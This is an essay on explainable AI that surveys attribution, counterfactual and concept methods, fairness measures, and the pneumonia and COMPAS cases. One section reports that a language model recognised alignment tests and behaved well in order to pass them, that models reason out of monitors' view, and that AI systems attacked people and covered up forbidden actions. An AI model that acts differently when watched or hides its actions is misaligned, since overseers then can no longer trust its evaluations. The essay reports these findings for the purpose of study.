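# Why explainability is pursued in machine learning, and whether explanations serve fairness, bias detection, verification and science

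## What counts as an explanation, and the four purposes it is meant to serve

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of trained machine-learning models understandable to people. A programmer writes the rules of a tax calculator by hand, whereas someone building a lending model by machine learning collects past loan applications, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit those records. The result is a function that takes a new applicant's details and returns a score or a decision.

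A person can check a model's calculation on paper if it has only a handful of parameters. A model is opaque when nobody can do that, even with access to every parameter. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million parameters that performs some ten billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture. Opacity is different from secrecy, since a company can keep a simple ten-line formula secret, and ResNet stays opaque even when all its parameters are published.

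An explanation, in the broad usage, is information given to a person about why a model produced an output or how the model works in general. Attempts to be stricter have not produced agreement. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tie the definition to an audience, since details that make a model clear to an engineer may leave a loan applicant none the wiser. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still find no consensus on what constitutes an explanation. They had a language model go through 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, and only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. (The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the figure is approximate.)

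Part of the difficulty is that people want two conflicting things from an explanation. Gilpin and colleagues call them interpretability, meaning that a person can understand the explanation, and completeness, meaning that it describes the system accurately enough to predict its behaviour in many situations. Printing every operation and parameter can always give a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network, but nobody could use it. A short explanation is usable because it leaves things out, but it may then not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model actually computes.

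### How the demand grew

People wanted AI systems to explain their results long before deep learning. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s used rules written by people, and MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, could show the rules behind a diagnosis. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, recall that engineers wanted such traces for testing and for winning users' trust. The traces served neither aim very well, because developers often found them hard to interpret and specialists did not recognise their own reasoning in them. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, recount that the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski held in the 1980s that people should be able to interpret the results of machine learning in natural language, and that researchers were trying to understand neural networks in the 1990s. The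 deep networks of the 2010s contained no rules to show. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up the programme that gave XAI its name so that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. In 2016 the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues reported that COMPAS, a widely used tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, was unreliable and racially biased, and Gilpin and colleagues open their case for explanation with that report. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues date the surge in publications on XAI to 2017.

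### The kinds of explanation

The main distinction is between interpretable models, which a person can follow directly, and post hoc explanations, which researchers compute after training for a model that nobody can follow directly.

A lender's scoring table can be an interpretable model. Suppose an income above £30,000 adds 2 points, three years in the same job adds 2 more, a missed payment in the past year subtracts 3, and the lender approves anyone with at least 2 points. An applicant to whom all three entries apply scores 1 and is refused. Anyone can see from the table that the missed payment made the difference, so no separate explanation is needed. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer such models where they are feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build a large language model in this form.

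The most familiar post hoc method is feature attribution, which scores each input feature for its part in an output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a version called LIME, which works on any classifier because it needs only inputs and outputs. To explain how a classifier labeled a message, LIME makes many copies of the message, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum of words to the results, using at most a small, fixed number of words and counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The words' weights are the explanation, and they apply to messages close to the original, not to the model as a whole.

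Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. The words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful link to the task.

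For images, attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affected the label. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early source for the technique, describes a map for one image and one class. It is calculated from gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Preece and colleagues show a map of a traffic scene with the regions that mattered most for the label "congested" in red. They made theirs with LIME, a different method, so a saliency map is a way of displaying scores that can be calculated in quite different ways.

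SHAP, the third common form of attribution, borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the score of feature *i* as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S+i)-v(S)\bigr)$$

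Here *n* is the number of features in the model, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *i*, with *s* the number of features in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known, and *v*(*S* + *i*) is the expected output when *i* is also known. The term in brackets is the change in expected output from learning *i*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*, so the sum is the average contribution of *i* over all orderings.

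Take a linear credit model with two unrelated features:

score = 20 + (income in thousands of pounds) − 5 × (missed payments)

The average applicant earns £40,000 and has missed one payment, so the average score is 20 + 40 − 5 = 55. One applicant earns £30,000 and has missed four, which gives 20 + 30 − 20 = 30. The formula has to share out the gap of −25. If only the income is known, the expected score is 20 + 30 − 5 = 45; if only the missed payments are known, it is 20 + 40 − 20 = 40. With two features there are two orders, each with weight ½:

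- Income: ½ × (45 − 55) + ½ × (30 − 40) = −10
- Missed payments: ½ × (40 − 55) + ½ × (30 − 45) = −15

The two scores add up to −25, as they should. For a linear model with unrelated features there is a shortcut, the feature's weight times its distance from the average: 1 × (30 − 40) = −10 and −5 × (4 − 1) = −15. (Lundberg and Lee print the intercept, here 20, as the starting point for this case. The sum works only from the average output, 55, which is what their general definition gives.)

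The order made no difference in this example, but it does when features interact. If a model awards 10 points only to applicants who have both a job and a guarantor, whichever fact is added second appears to contribute all 10, and averaging over the two orders gives each fact 5. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact values require a lot of computation because 20 features have more than a million subsets, so the SHAP software approximates them.

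Uniqueness does not settle what it means for a feature to be "unknown". Suppose a model uses income alone, and postcode happens to track income perfectly. If knowing the postcode counts as knowing the income, the formula splits the credit equally between them. If the software treats the features as independent, a common approximation, postcode gets nothing. Both answers are correct Shapley values of slightly different games, and anyone who wants to know whether postcode "matters" has to choose between them. (Even a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature, can receive a score.)

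A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, rather than giving scores. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have secured it. Ideally the explanation describes the smallest change that suffices, but Wachter and colleagues would often rather offer several, because the person may be unable to make the smallest one. They intend these explanations to help the affected person understand the decision, contest it, or find recourse, meaning steps that would lead to a favourable decision next time.

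Concept-based methods start from ideas that people use, such as stripes, instead of single pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method, TCAV. An analyst collects pictures of striped things (30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations, which are the intermediate numbers at some layer. A simple classifier then finds the direction that separates the striped pictures' activations from the random ones. The analyst nudges the activations of many zebra photographs along that direction and counts the share for which the "zebra" score rises. Because any random set of pictures yields some direction, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with fresh random pictures and discard concepts whose share does not differ reliably from one half. Stripes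 passed this test for the zebra class, and passed again in *FastCAV* (2025), which presents a faster way to find the direction.

Training-data attribution ranks training examples by their influence on an output. For a traffic picture labelled "congested", it would return the training photographs that most influenced that label. Preece and colleagues illustrate a related but looser method, explanation by example, which shows the new picture between two training pictures that the model rated slightly less and slightly more congested. Those two pictures resemble the new one, but they may not have influenced its label.

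Other researchers study a network's internal representations. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish explaining why an input led to an output from explaining what information the network contains, and compare the latter to inspecting a program's data structures. In network dissection, for instance, researchers test how well single units in an image network detect labelled objects, parts, textures or colours. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability go further and try to reverse-engineer the network's computation.

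Large language models have added a kind of explanation that needs no extra method. A user can ask for reasons along with an answer, or have the model write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model that recommends refusing a loan might add that the applicant's income is unstable. Such text is often plausible, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) uses to mean that it is convincing or resembles human reasoning. Plausible text need not be faithful, and *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) notes that a fluent rationale for a wrong answer can make the error harder to notice.

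The most common methods on this list differ between research papers and practice. In the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, concept-based methods were the most common topic, at 31%, and data attribution was the least common, at 2%. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they asked about a recent project, 24 had used feature attribution.

### Two measures of fairness

Whether explanations help make decisions fair depends on what "fair" means. Much of the technical debate relies on two measures of fairness. Both concern a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, for which discrimination is legally or morally restricted.

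Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. A lender that approves 60 of 100 men and 30 of 50 women satisfies it, at 60% each. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) write it as Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the decision and A the group. They propose an alternative, equal opportunity, which compares only the qualified members of each group, here those who would repay (Y = 1). It is written as Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). If 50 of the men and 20 of the women would repay, and the lender approves 45 of those men and 18 of those women, it satisfies equal opportunity, at 90% each.

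The measures can conflict. A lender with perfect foresight would approve only the 50 men and 20 women who will repay. This satisfies equal opportunity, because all the reliable applicants in both groups are approved, but it violates demographic parity, because 50% of the men and only 40% of the women get loans. A different lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving all 50 reliable men, 10 unreliable men, and 30 women who will all default. Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity partly because it allows this. They also reject the simple remedy of hiding the protected attribute from the model, since other features the model can use usually carry the same information. Such features are called proxies. A postcode, for example, may be a proxy for race.

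Computing either measure requires the decisions, each person's group and, for equal opportunity, the true outcomes, but no explanation of the model. However, Hardt and colleagues prove that situations people might judge quite differently can produce identical statistics, so no test of this type can tell them apart. Anyone who hopes explanations will contribute to fairness can start with these cases.

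### Who wants what

Gilpin and colleagues name three purposes for explanation: fairness, finding problems in the training data, and ensuring that a system performs as expected. The fourth, scientific insight, appears in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021), which draws on more than 100 publications to list 29 things that people hope to gain from explainability. Langer and colleagues assigned each to one or more of five groups: the developers who build a system, the deployers who decide to introduce it, the users who work with its outputs (doctors, judges, loan officers), the affected parties it helps make decisions about, and the regulators who set the rules. These assignments are rough because Langer and colleagues relied on common sense where a publication did not specify who wanted something.

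The first purpose is to establish whether decisions meet a stated standard of fairness, and to correct them if they do not. Langer and colleagues attribute this aim to affected parties and regulators. Deployers share it because they are responsible for a system's legal compliance, and some lawyers read European data-protection law as granting a right to an explanation. Langer and colleagues describe a fair system as one in which protected attributes have suitably limited influence on the decision process. Their standard concerns how the model decides, whereas Hardt and colleagues set a standard for its results. Explanation seems far more necessary for checking the decision process than for checking the results.

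Finding bias in the training data is a separate task from detecting unfairness, although people often confuse them. The records may be skewed, mislabelled, or full of accidental patterns like the word "Posting", which harmed no social group. And a model can fail demographic parity even when every record behind it is accurate. Finding bias in the data is mainly a concern for developers. The inventory doesn't list it separately, but mentions it as a way to improve accuracy and detect unfairness. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues explicitly give it as a reason to design for interpretability from the start.

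Verification, the third purpose, means checking that a system does what its makers intended. It is mainly a concern for developers, but deployers who must vouch for a system's safety also depend on the result. Software engineers use the word more narrowly, distinguishing verification (building the system right) from validation (building the right system). Preece and colleagues repeat this distinction and suggest that users and ethicists care more about validation. In writing about explainability, "works as intended" generally covers both.

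The last purpose is to let people in other sciences learn from models and work with them. Langer and colleagues list scientists among the users here. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question of why a system denied someone credit from the similar-sounding question of why that person is not creditworthy. An explanation of the model answers the first question. A scientist usually wants an answer to the second, which is about the world, and a model can predict well from proxies without containing that answer.

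The practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned leaned towards the goals of developers and scientists. Of the 34, 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust, 18 wanted to debug a model, and three mentioned compliance with regulations. Trust also has the longest list of sources in the inventory by Langer and colleagues. It is an odd goal to set beside the others, since people can come to trust a system that is unfair or broken. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust when users cannot understand the description's limitations.

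### Knowing that a system is fair and making it fair

Langer and colleagues divide each of these wishes into a substantial side, which is satisfied when the system has the property in question, and an epistemic side, which is satisfied when the person concerned can know whether, and how far, the system has it. Explanations bear directly on the epistemic side. A regulator can learn from an explanation that a hiring model penalises women, but the model will continue to do so until somebody changes it.

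The two sides coincide more closely for some wishes than for others. Langer and colleagues give user autonomy as a case where they nearly coincide, because understanding a recommendation makes someone freer in deciding whether to follow it. The two sides hardly coincide for compliance with ethical principles, because understanding a system doesn't change it and can at most prompt a repair. Fairness, in the sense of how a system treats people, seems to belong with the second case, and so does bias in training data, which someone has to remove after finding it. Verification is epistemic by definition. Scientific insight is also epistemic, but the knowledge is about the world outside the system.

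Even on the epistemic side, most of the literature that Langer and colleagues reviewed asserted that explainability helps without testing whether it does. For fairness, their table lists 31 sources that claim or propose a benefit without investigating it empirically, and three that investigated it. The corresponding counts are 13 and zero for verification, and 17 and zero for science. The lack of tests does not show that explanations fail, and the review dates from 2021.

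Later counts also suggest that few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, had done so. That figure is probably too low, because they examined only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", and a paper can report an experiment without mentioning it there. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of their conference sample, and an earlier survey of 300 papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found them in one in five. Some of the existing tests are weak. Suh and colleagues found studies that only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, yes or no.

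## The case that explanation is needed

Researchers who think explanation is necessary usually start from the limits of testing. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave the best-known version of the argument. They speak of interpretability, but they mean the ability to explain a system to a person in understandable terms, which covers post hoc explanations as well as simple models. Their argument goes roughly like this:

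1. People want a machine-learning system to be more than accurate. They may also want it to be safe, fair or private.
2. Nobody can write some of these wishes down completely, either as a score or as a list of tests. An engineer can't list every situation that a semi-autonomous car must handle safely, and a lender can't list every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory.
3. Training can only aim at what someone has written down, and tests can only check that. A system can therefore do well on every measure and still fail at something its owners care about.
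4. People can often recognise bad reasoning when they see it, even if they could not have described it in advance.
5. A person who can see the system's reasoning therefore has a chance of catching failures that the tests missed.

Doshi-Velez and Kim never quite state that people can recognise bad reasoning on sight, but the conclusion depends on it.

They call the gap between what people want and what they have written down *incompleteness*, and distinguish it from uncertainty. Suppose a lender tests a model on 400 past loans and finds that it misjudges 10% of them. With so few loans, the true rate could easily be three percentage points higher or lower, but the lender knows about this uncertainty and can reduce it by testing more loans. Now suppose all the loans date from years of low unemployment, and nobody has thought about that. Because of this incompleteness, the figure could be wrong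 by any amount, and testing more loans from the same years won't help.

The argument does not cover every system. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences, and those that people have studied and used long enough to trust despite their imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Lives depend on collision avoidance, so a good enough track record can apparently replace an explanation even when mistakes would be serious.

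### How it applies to each purpose

A bank may want its loan decisions to be fair in a sense too abstract to program. It can forbid the model to disadvantage particular groups, but only in ways that somebody has thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Nobody meant to build gender stereotypes into them, and people noticed the stereotypes only afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim also concede that researchers have formally defined some kinds of fairness and privacy, and have made rapid progress on them without needing explanations. A bank that wants only demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates across groups, can check for it by counting approvals. Explanation matters for what such counts miss, such as the differences between situations that Hardt and colleagues proved to be statistically identical.

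Bias in training data is hard to catch because developers usually test a model on records held back from the same collection, which have the same flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the answer the model had to predict. A model could score well by reading the ID number and then fail on new patients. This would be hard to notice from the data and predictions alone, but an explanation that gave "patient ID" as a main reason would expose it.

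Verification is difficult partly because a system can have too many combinations of inputs to test them all. Just 40 yes-or-no inputs can be combined in about a trillion ways. The system's goal may also be wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a clinical system designed to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. It could pass every test of cholesterol control and still do patients little good.

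Scientists want knowledge, but nobody has a complete definition of knowledge for a model to optimize. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, scientists can at best ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that scientists may need an explanation of the model's general patterns and have days to study it, while a refused loan applicant needs the reasons for one decision and a doctor at a bedside needs an answer quickly.

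### Deciding whether to trust a model

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people need explanations to judge whether to trust a model. A doctor has to decide whether to act on one prediction, and a hospital has to decide whether to introduce a model. In both cases, they argue, people can use what they already know about the subject to accept or reject the model's reasons.

They tested this with the newsgroup classifier and a second version trained without many of the words that would not generalise. The cleaned version scored 88.6% on held-back messages, against the original's 94.0%, but on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism it scored 69.0%, against the original's 57.3%. The researchers then recruited people online with basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each saw explanations from both classifiers for a handful of messages, with at most six words highlighted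 in each. The participants were generally good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages. In another experiment, participants marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Three rounds of this took under 11 minutes of human work per classifier and produced much better results on the web pages.

This is direct evidence that explanations can help people who have only a misleading accuracy score. It is weaker evidence that they need explanations, because no group chose between the classifiers by reading messages and predictions alone. The researchers knew which classifier was better because they had tested both on new web pages, and a developer with those pages could have run the same test without any explanation.

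Samek, Wiegand and Müller's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists four reasons for wanting explanations: to verify a system, to improve it, to learn from it and to comply with the law. Its example for verification is a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. The model learned that people with asthma and heart problems were at lower risk than healthy people. This was true in the records because hospitals had watched those patients especially closely. Patients could have died if a hospital had relied on the model to decide who needed care. A test on the same hospitals' records would not catch the problem, because the pattern holds in those records, but a doctor who was shown the pattern would see at once that it made no medical sense.

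One argument for explanation is that it helps developers improve a model, because they can repair a weakness more easily once they understand it. Another draws on experiments in which models classified equally well but relied on very different features, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one over another.

Samek and colleagues' example of learning from a system is less convincing. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly through a move that no expert had expected. Samek and colleagues assume that professionals have since adopted its strategies. If so, the players learned by studying the moves, without an explanation of the network that chose them. Their claim that only explainable models are useful in the sciences is also too strong. *Why is explainability important?*, from the teaching site XAI Tutorials, points out that accuracy alone is enough for some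 scientific work, such as filtering telescope observations for targets worth a closer look.

There is also a legal reason: if a law requires an explanation, a company needs one whether or not it improves any decision. Samek and colleagues mention the European Union's "right to explanation" and the problem of deciding who is responsible when a system makes a mistake. The EU's data-protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but does not specify how much a company has to tell them.

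### Models that recognise a test

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that large language models need to be explained. Nobody can say precisely why such a model chooses one word over another, and Amodei traces many of the dangers of AI to this opacity. Developers can find jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, only by trial and error. Lenders can't use opaque models for mortgages where the law demands reasons, and biologists get accurate predictions about proteins that give them little insight. Deception is the hardest case, because a deceptive model would behave well when tested. Amodei compares relying on its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

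Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI, an examination of a model's internals that would probably find any tendency to lie or seek power, along with many other flaws. The scan would be an independent check on training. Developers should be very reluctant to train a model on the results, because doing so would destroy that independence.

This worry closely fits an episode later in 2025, when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this awareness by subtracting a pattern associated with it from the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. Doshi-Velez and Kim had worried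 about situations missing from the tests. Here the same situations gave different results depending on whether the model recognised them as tests, so adding more situations would not have helped. The researchers still had to observe the model's behaviour to measure the 8%, so the work on its internals repaired the behavioural test rather than replacing it.

Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidence of dangerous behavior by AI systems has also grown. In 2025 Amodei knew of no solid evidence of deception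 in truly real-world settings, but by December 2026 Lindsey cited cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often want to know what drove the model's decisions, which may not be clear from its outputs.

### Discovery, optimisation and certification

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, make the case for science and engineering, where they separate three uses of explanation.

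Scientists want to discover mechanisms as well as make predictions. Vinuesa and colleagues recommend methods such as symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data. They would accept some loss of accuracy to get a simple mechanism that holds in new conditions. Such an equation is itself an interpretable model, so their recommendation supports interpretable models at least as much as post hoc explanations of opaque ones.

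In optimisation, engineers want to know which part of a system to change. One example is a controller that learns by trial and error to reduce the drag of a turbulent flow. Researchers used SHAP to find which structures in the flow mattered most and based the controller's reward on those. It did better than a controller rewarded directly for lowering drag. This is relatively strong evidence that explanations can help, because the benefit was measured physically and doesn't depend on whether anyone found the explanation satisfying.

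Certifying a system means establishing that it is safe enough to use and, if it fails, working out what went wrong. Vinuesa and colleagues want to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", and compare explanation to the inspection of a structure. An inspector would check whether a model's explanations agreed with known physics, such as the conservation of energy, and stayed stable in unusual conditions. Inconsistent explanations would suggest that the model was being used beyond what it can handle reliably. They propose this method but describe no system certified with it. They grant that a perfect model would not need such inspection, but consider such a model utopian. Their scheme does not treat fairness separately, although they expect certification to uncover some biases.

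### From the need to a remedy

All of this supports the claim that tests can miss something important, but it doesn't show that any existing explanation method supplies what is missing. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one of several ways to make the gaps visible.

An explanation can fill a gap only if it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. Samek and colleagues show how easily an explanation can be misread, using a picture that a network correctly labelled "rooster". One method highlighted the bird's red comb and wattle. A saliency map calculated from gradients would instead highlight the yellow flowers in front of the bird, because changing them could reveal more of the rooster. Anyone who took that map as the network's reasons would conclude that the network had confused roosters with flowers.

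A person also has to understand the explanation and notice the fault. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, which achieves nothing until someone receives it correctly, but few papers check whether people understand the explanations. And if there are a trillion inputs, too many to test, there are also too many explanations to read. Ribeiro and colleagues reduce this problem by selecting a few varied examples that cover the most important features. Their participants did better with these than with random examples, though the selection could still miss a rare fault.

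Progress on the scan that Amodei hopes for has been mixed. Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model by 2025, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind regard near-complete reverse-engineering as far out of reach. They had expected classifiers built on such concepts to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has also turned from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

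If these methods keep failing, that will be evidence against them, but it won't close the gap in the tests. The claim that explanation is *needed* would be weaker if, for example, opaque systems built up long, safe records in medicine or lending, as collision avoidance has done in aviation. It would also be weaker if tests designed without explanations regularly caught faults like the one in the pneumonia model before anyone was harmed.

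The claim that explanation *helps* is easier to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend testing whether explanations help real users doing real work find more errors, discover more facts or discriminate less. They also recommend comparing these users with people given human-written explanations. If users given a model's explanations did no better than users given only its outputs and the same amount of time, the explanations would have failed at their purpose, however sensible they looked.

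Anthropic has run an exercise that comes close to such a trial for language models. One team planted a flaw in a model, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei finds this encouraging, but it doesn't show whether they succeeded because of the tools. To find out, Anthropic would have to give the tools to some teams at random and withhold them from the rest. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If it meets that goal, teams with the tools should by then be finding planted flaws that the others miss.

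## The case for models that people can read directly

A lender that uses a simple scoring table doesn't need a separate explanation, so it doesn't have to check whether one is faithful to the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues more generally that organisations should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones when a decision can seriously affect someone's life, such as a decision about bail, treatment or credit.

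Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the simpler model always matched the original, the lender could use it instead. Otherwise, it is sometimes wrong about what the original does.

Suppose an opaque model refuses loans to 1,000 people, and the simple model used to explain it agrees in 90% of those cases. In the other 100, the simple model would have approved the loan, so it can't explain the refusal. The lender can find these cases by running both models, but this won't show whether the models agree for the same reasons in the remaining 900. Rudin thinks Angwin and colleagues overlooked this problem when they examined COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They built a linear model of its scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and its scores may be related to race only through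 features correlated with it, such as age and criminal history.

Some explanations, however, do not imitate a whole model and can be exactly true, such as "You would have got the loan on an income of £45,000". Rudin complains that these more modest explanations leave out too much. In one example, the saliency map showing why a network might label a photograph "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

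Rudin also has practical objections to complicated models. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to take it into account themselves, but many may not know that COMPAS leaves it out. A readable formula would make the omission obvious. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record.

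### The pneumonia model

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk is a good case for readable models because nobody found the flaw by explaining an opaque one. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell the full story. In the mid-1990s researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.)

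A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld from asthmatics the treatment that made them appear to be at low risk.

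The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead, which had the same flaw but in a single weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

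Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died, to see whether a model could be both accurate and readable. They used a generalised additive model with 46 single features and ten pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *p* is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each *f* is a graph learned from the data, either a curve for a single feature or a heat map for a pair. To score a patient, a doctor reads one value off each of the 56 graphs and adds them up. The baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise the risk of an otherwise average patient to about 23%.

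The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. An expert can repair this by deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, which the earlier team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended investigating before changing anything. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led them to discover that the records gave a rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because zero stood for any normal rate.

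Making the model readable reduced its accuracy little, if at all, in this case. The additive model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for random forests, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The 1990s neural networks had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which puts them roughly level with the additive model.

The repair depends on medical judgement, though. If nearly all the asthmatics received aggressive care, nobody can use the records to test the redrawn graph, because they don't show how asthmatics would fare without that care. Deleting a pattern that is true in the records would probably slightly worsen the model's test score. Caruana (2022) points out that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care, and needs repair only when doctors use it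 to choose treatment.

Additive models can also grow too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second one, with almost 4,000 features, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It predicted as well as boosted trees but had more than 4,000 graphs, so they showed only the six that contributed most to each patient's risk. This is much like feature attribution, except that the scores are the exact values the model adds up rather than approximations.

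### Why an accurate readable model may exist

Several models usually fit the same data about equally well. Suppose two models each misjudge 100 of 1,000 loan applicants, but only 40 of those applicants are the same people. The models are equally accurate, yet they disagree about 120 applicants. This is called model multiplicity. Rudin uses the term *Rashomon set* for all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. She argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. That is a good reason to look for one, though it may not exist. The set should be smaller when data are plentiful and the outcome is easy to predict.

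Finding the readable model can be a hard computational problem. One approach is to minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting the error rate by at least one percentage point. A program called CORELS searches for the best possible list of rules by this measure. Using records from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to produce a list that predicts arrest within two years for:

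- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a few rules can match an expensive commercial product, but doesn't show that they can match the best machine learning.

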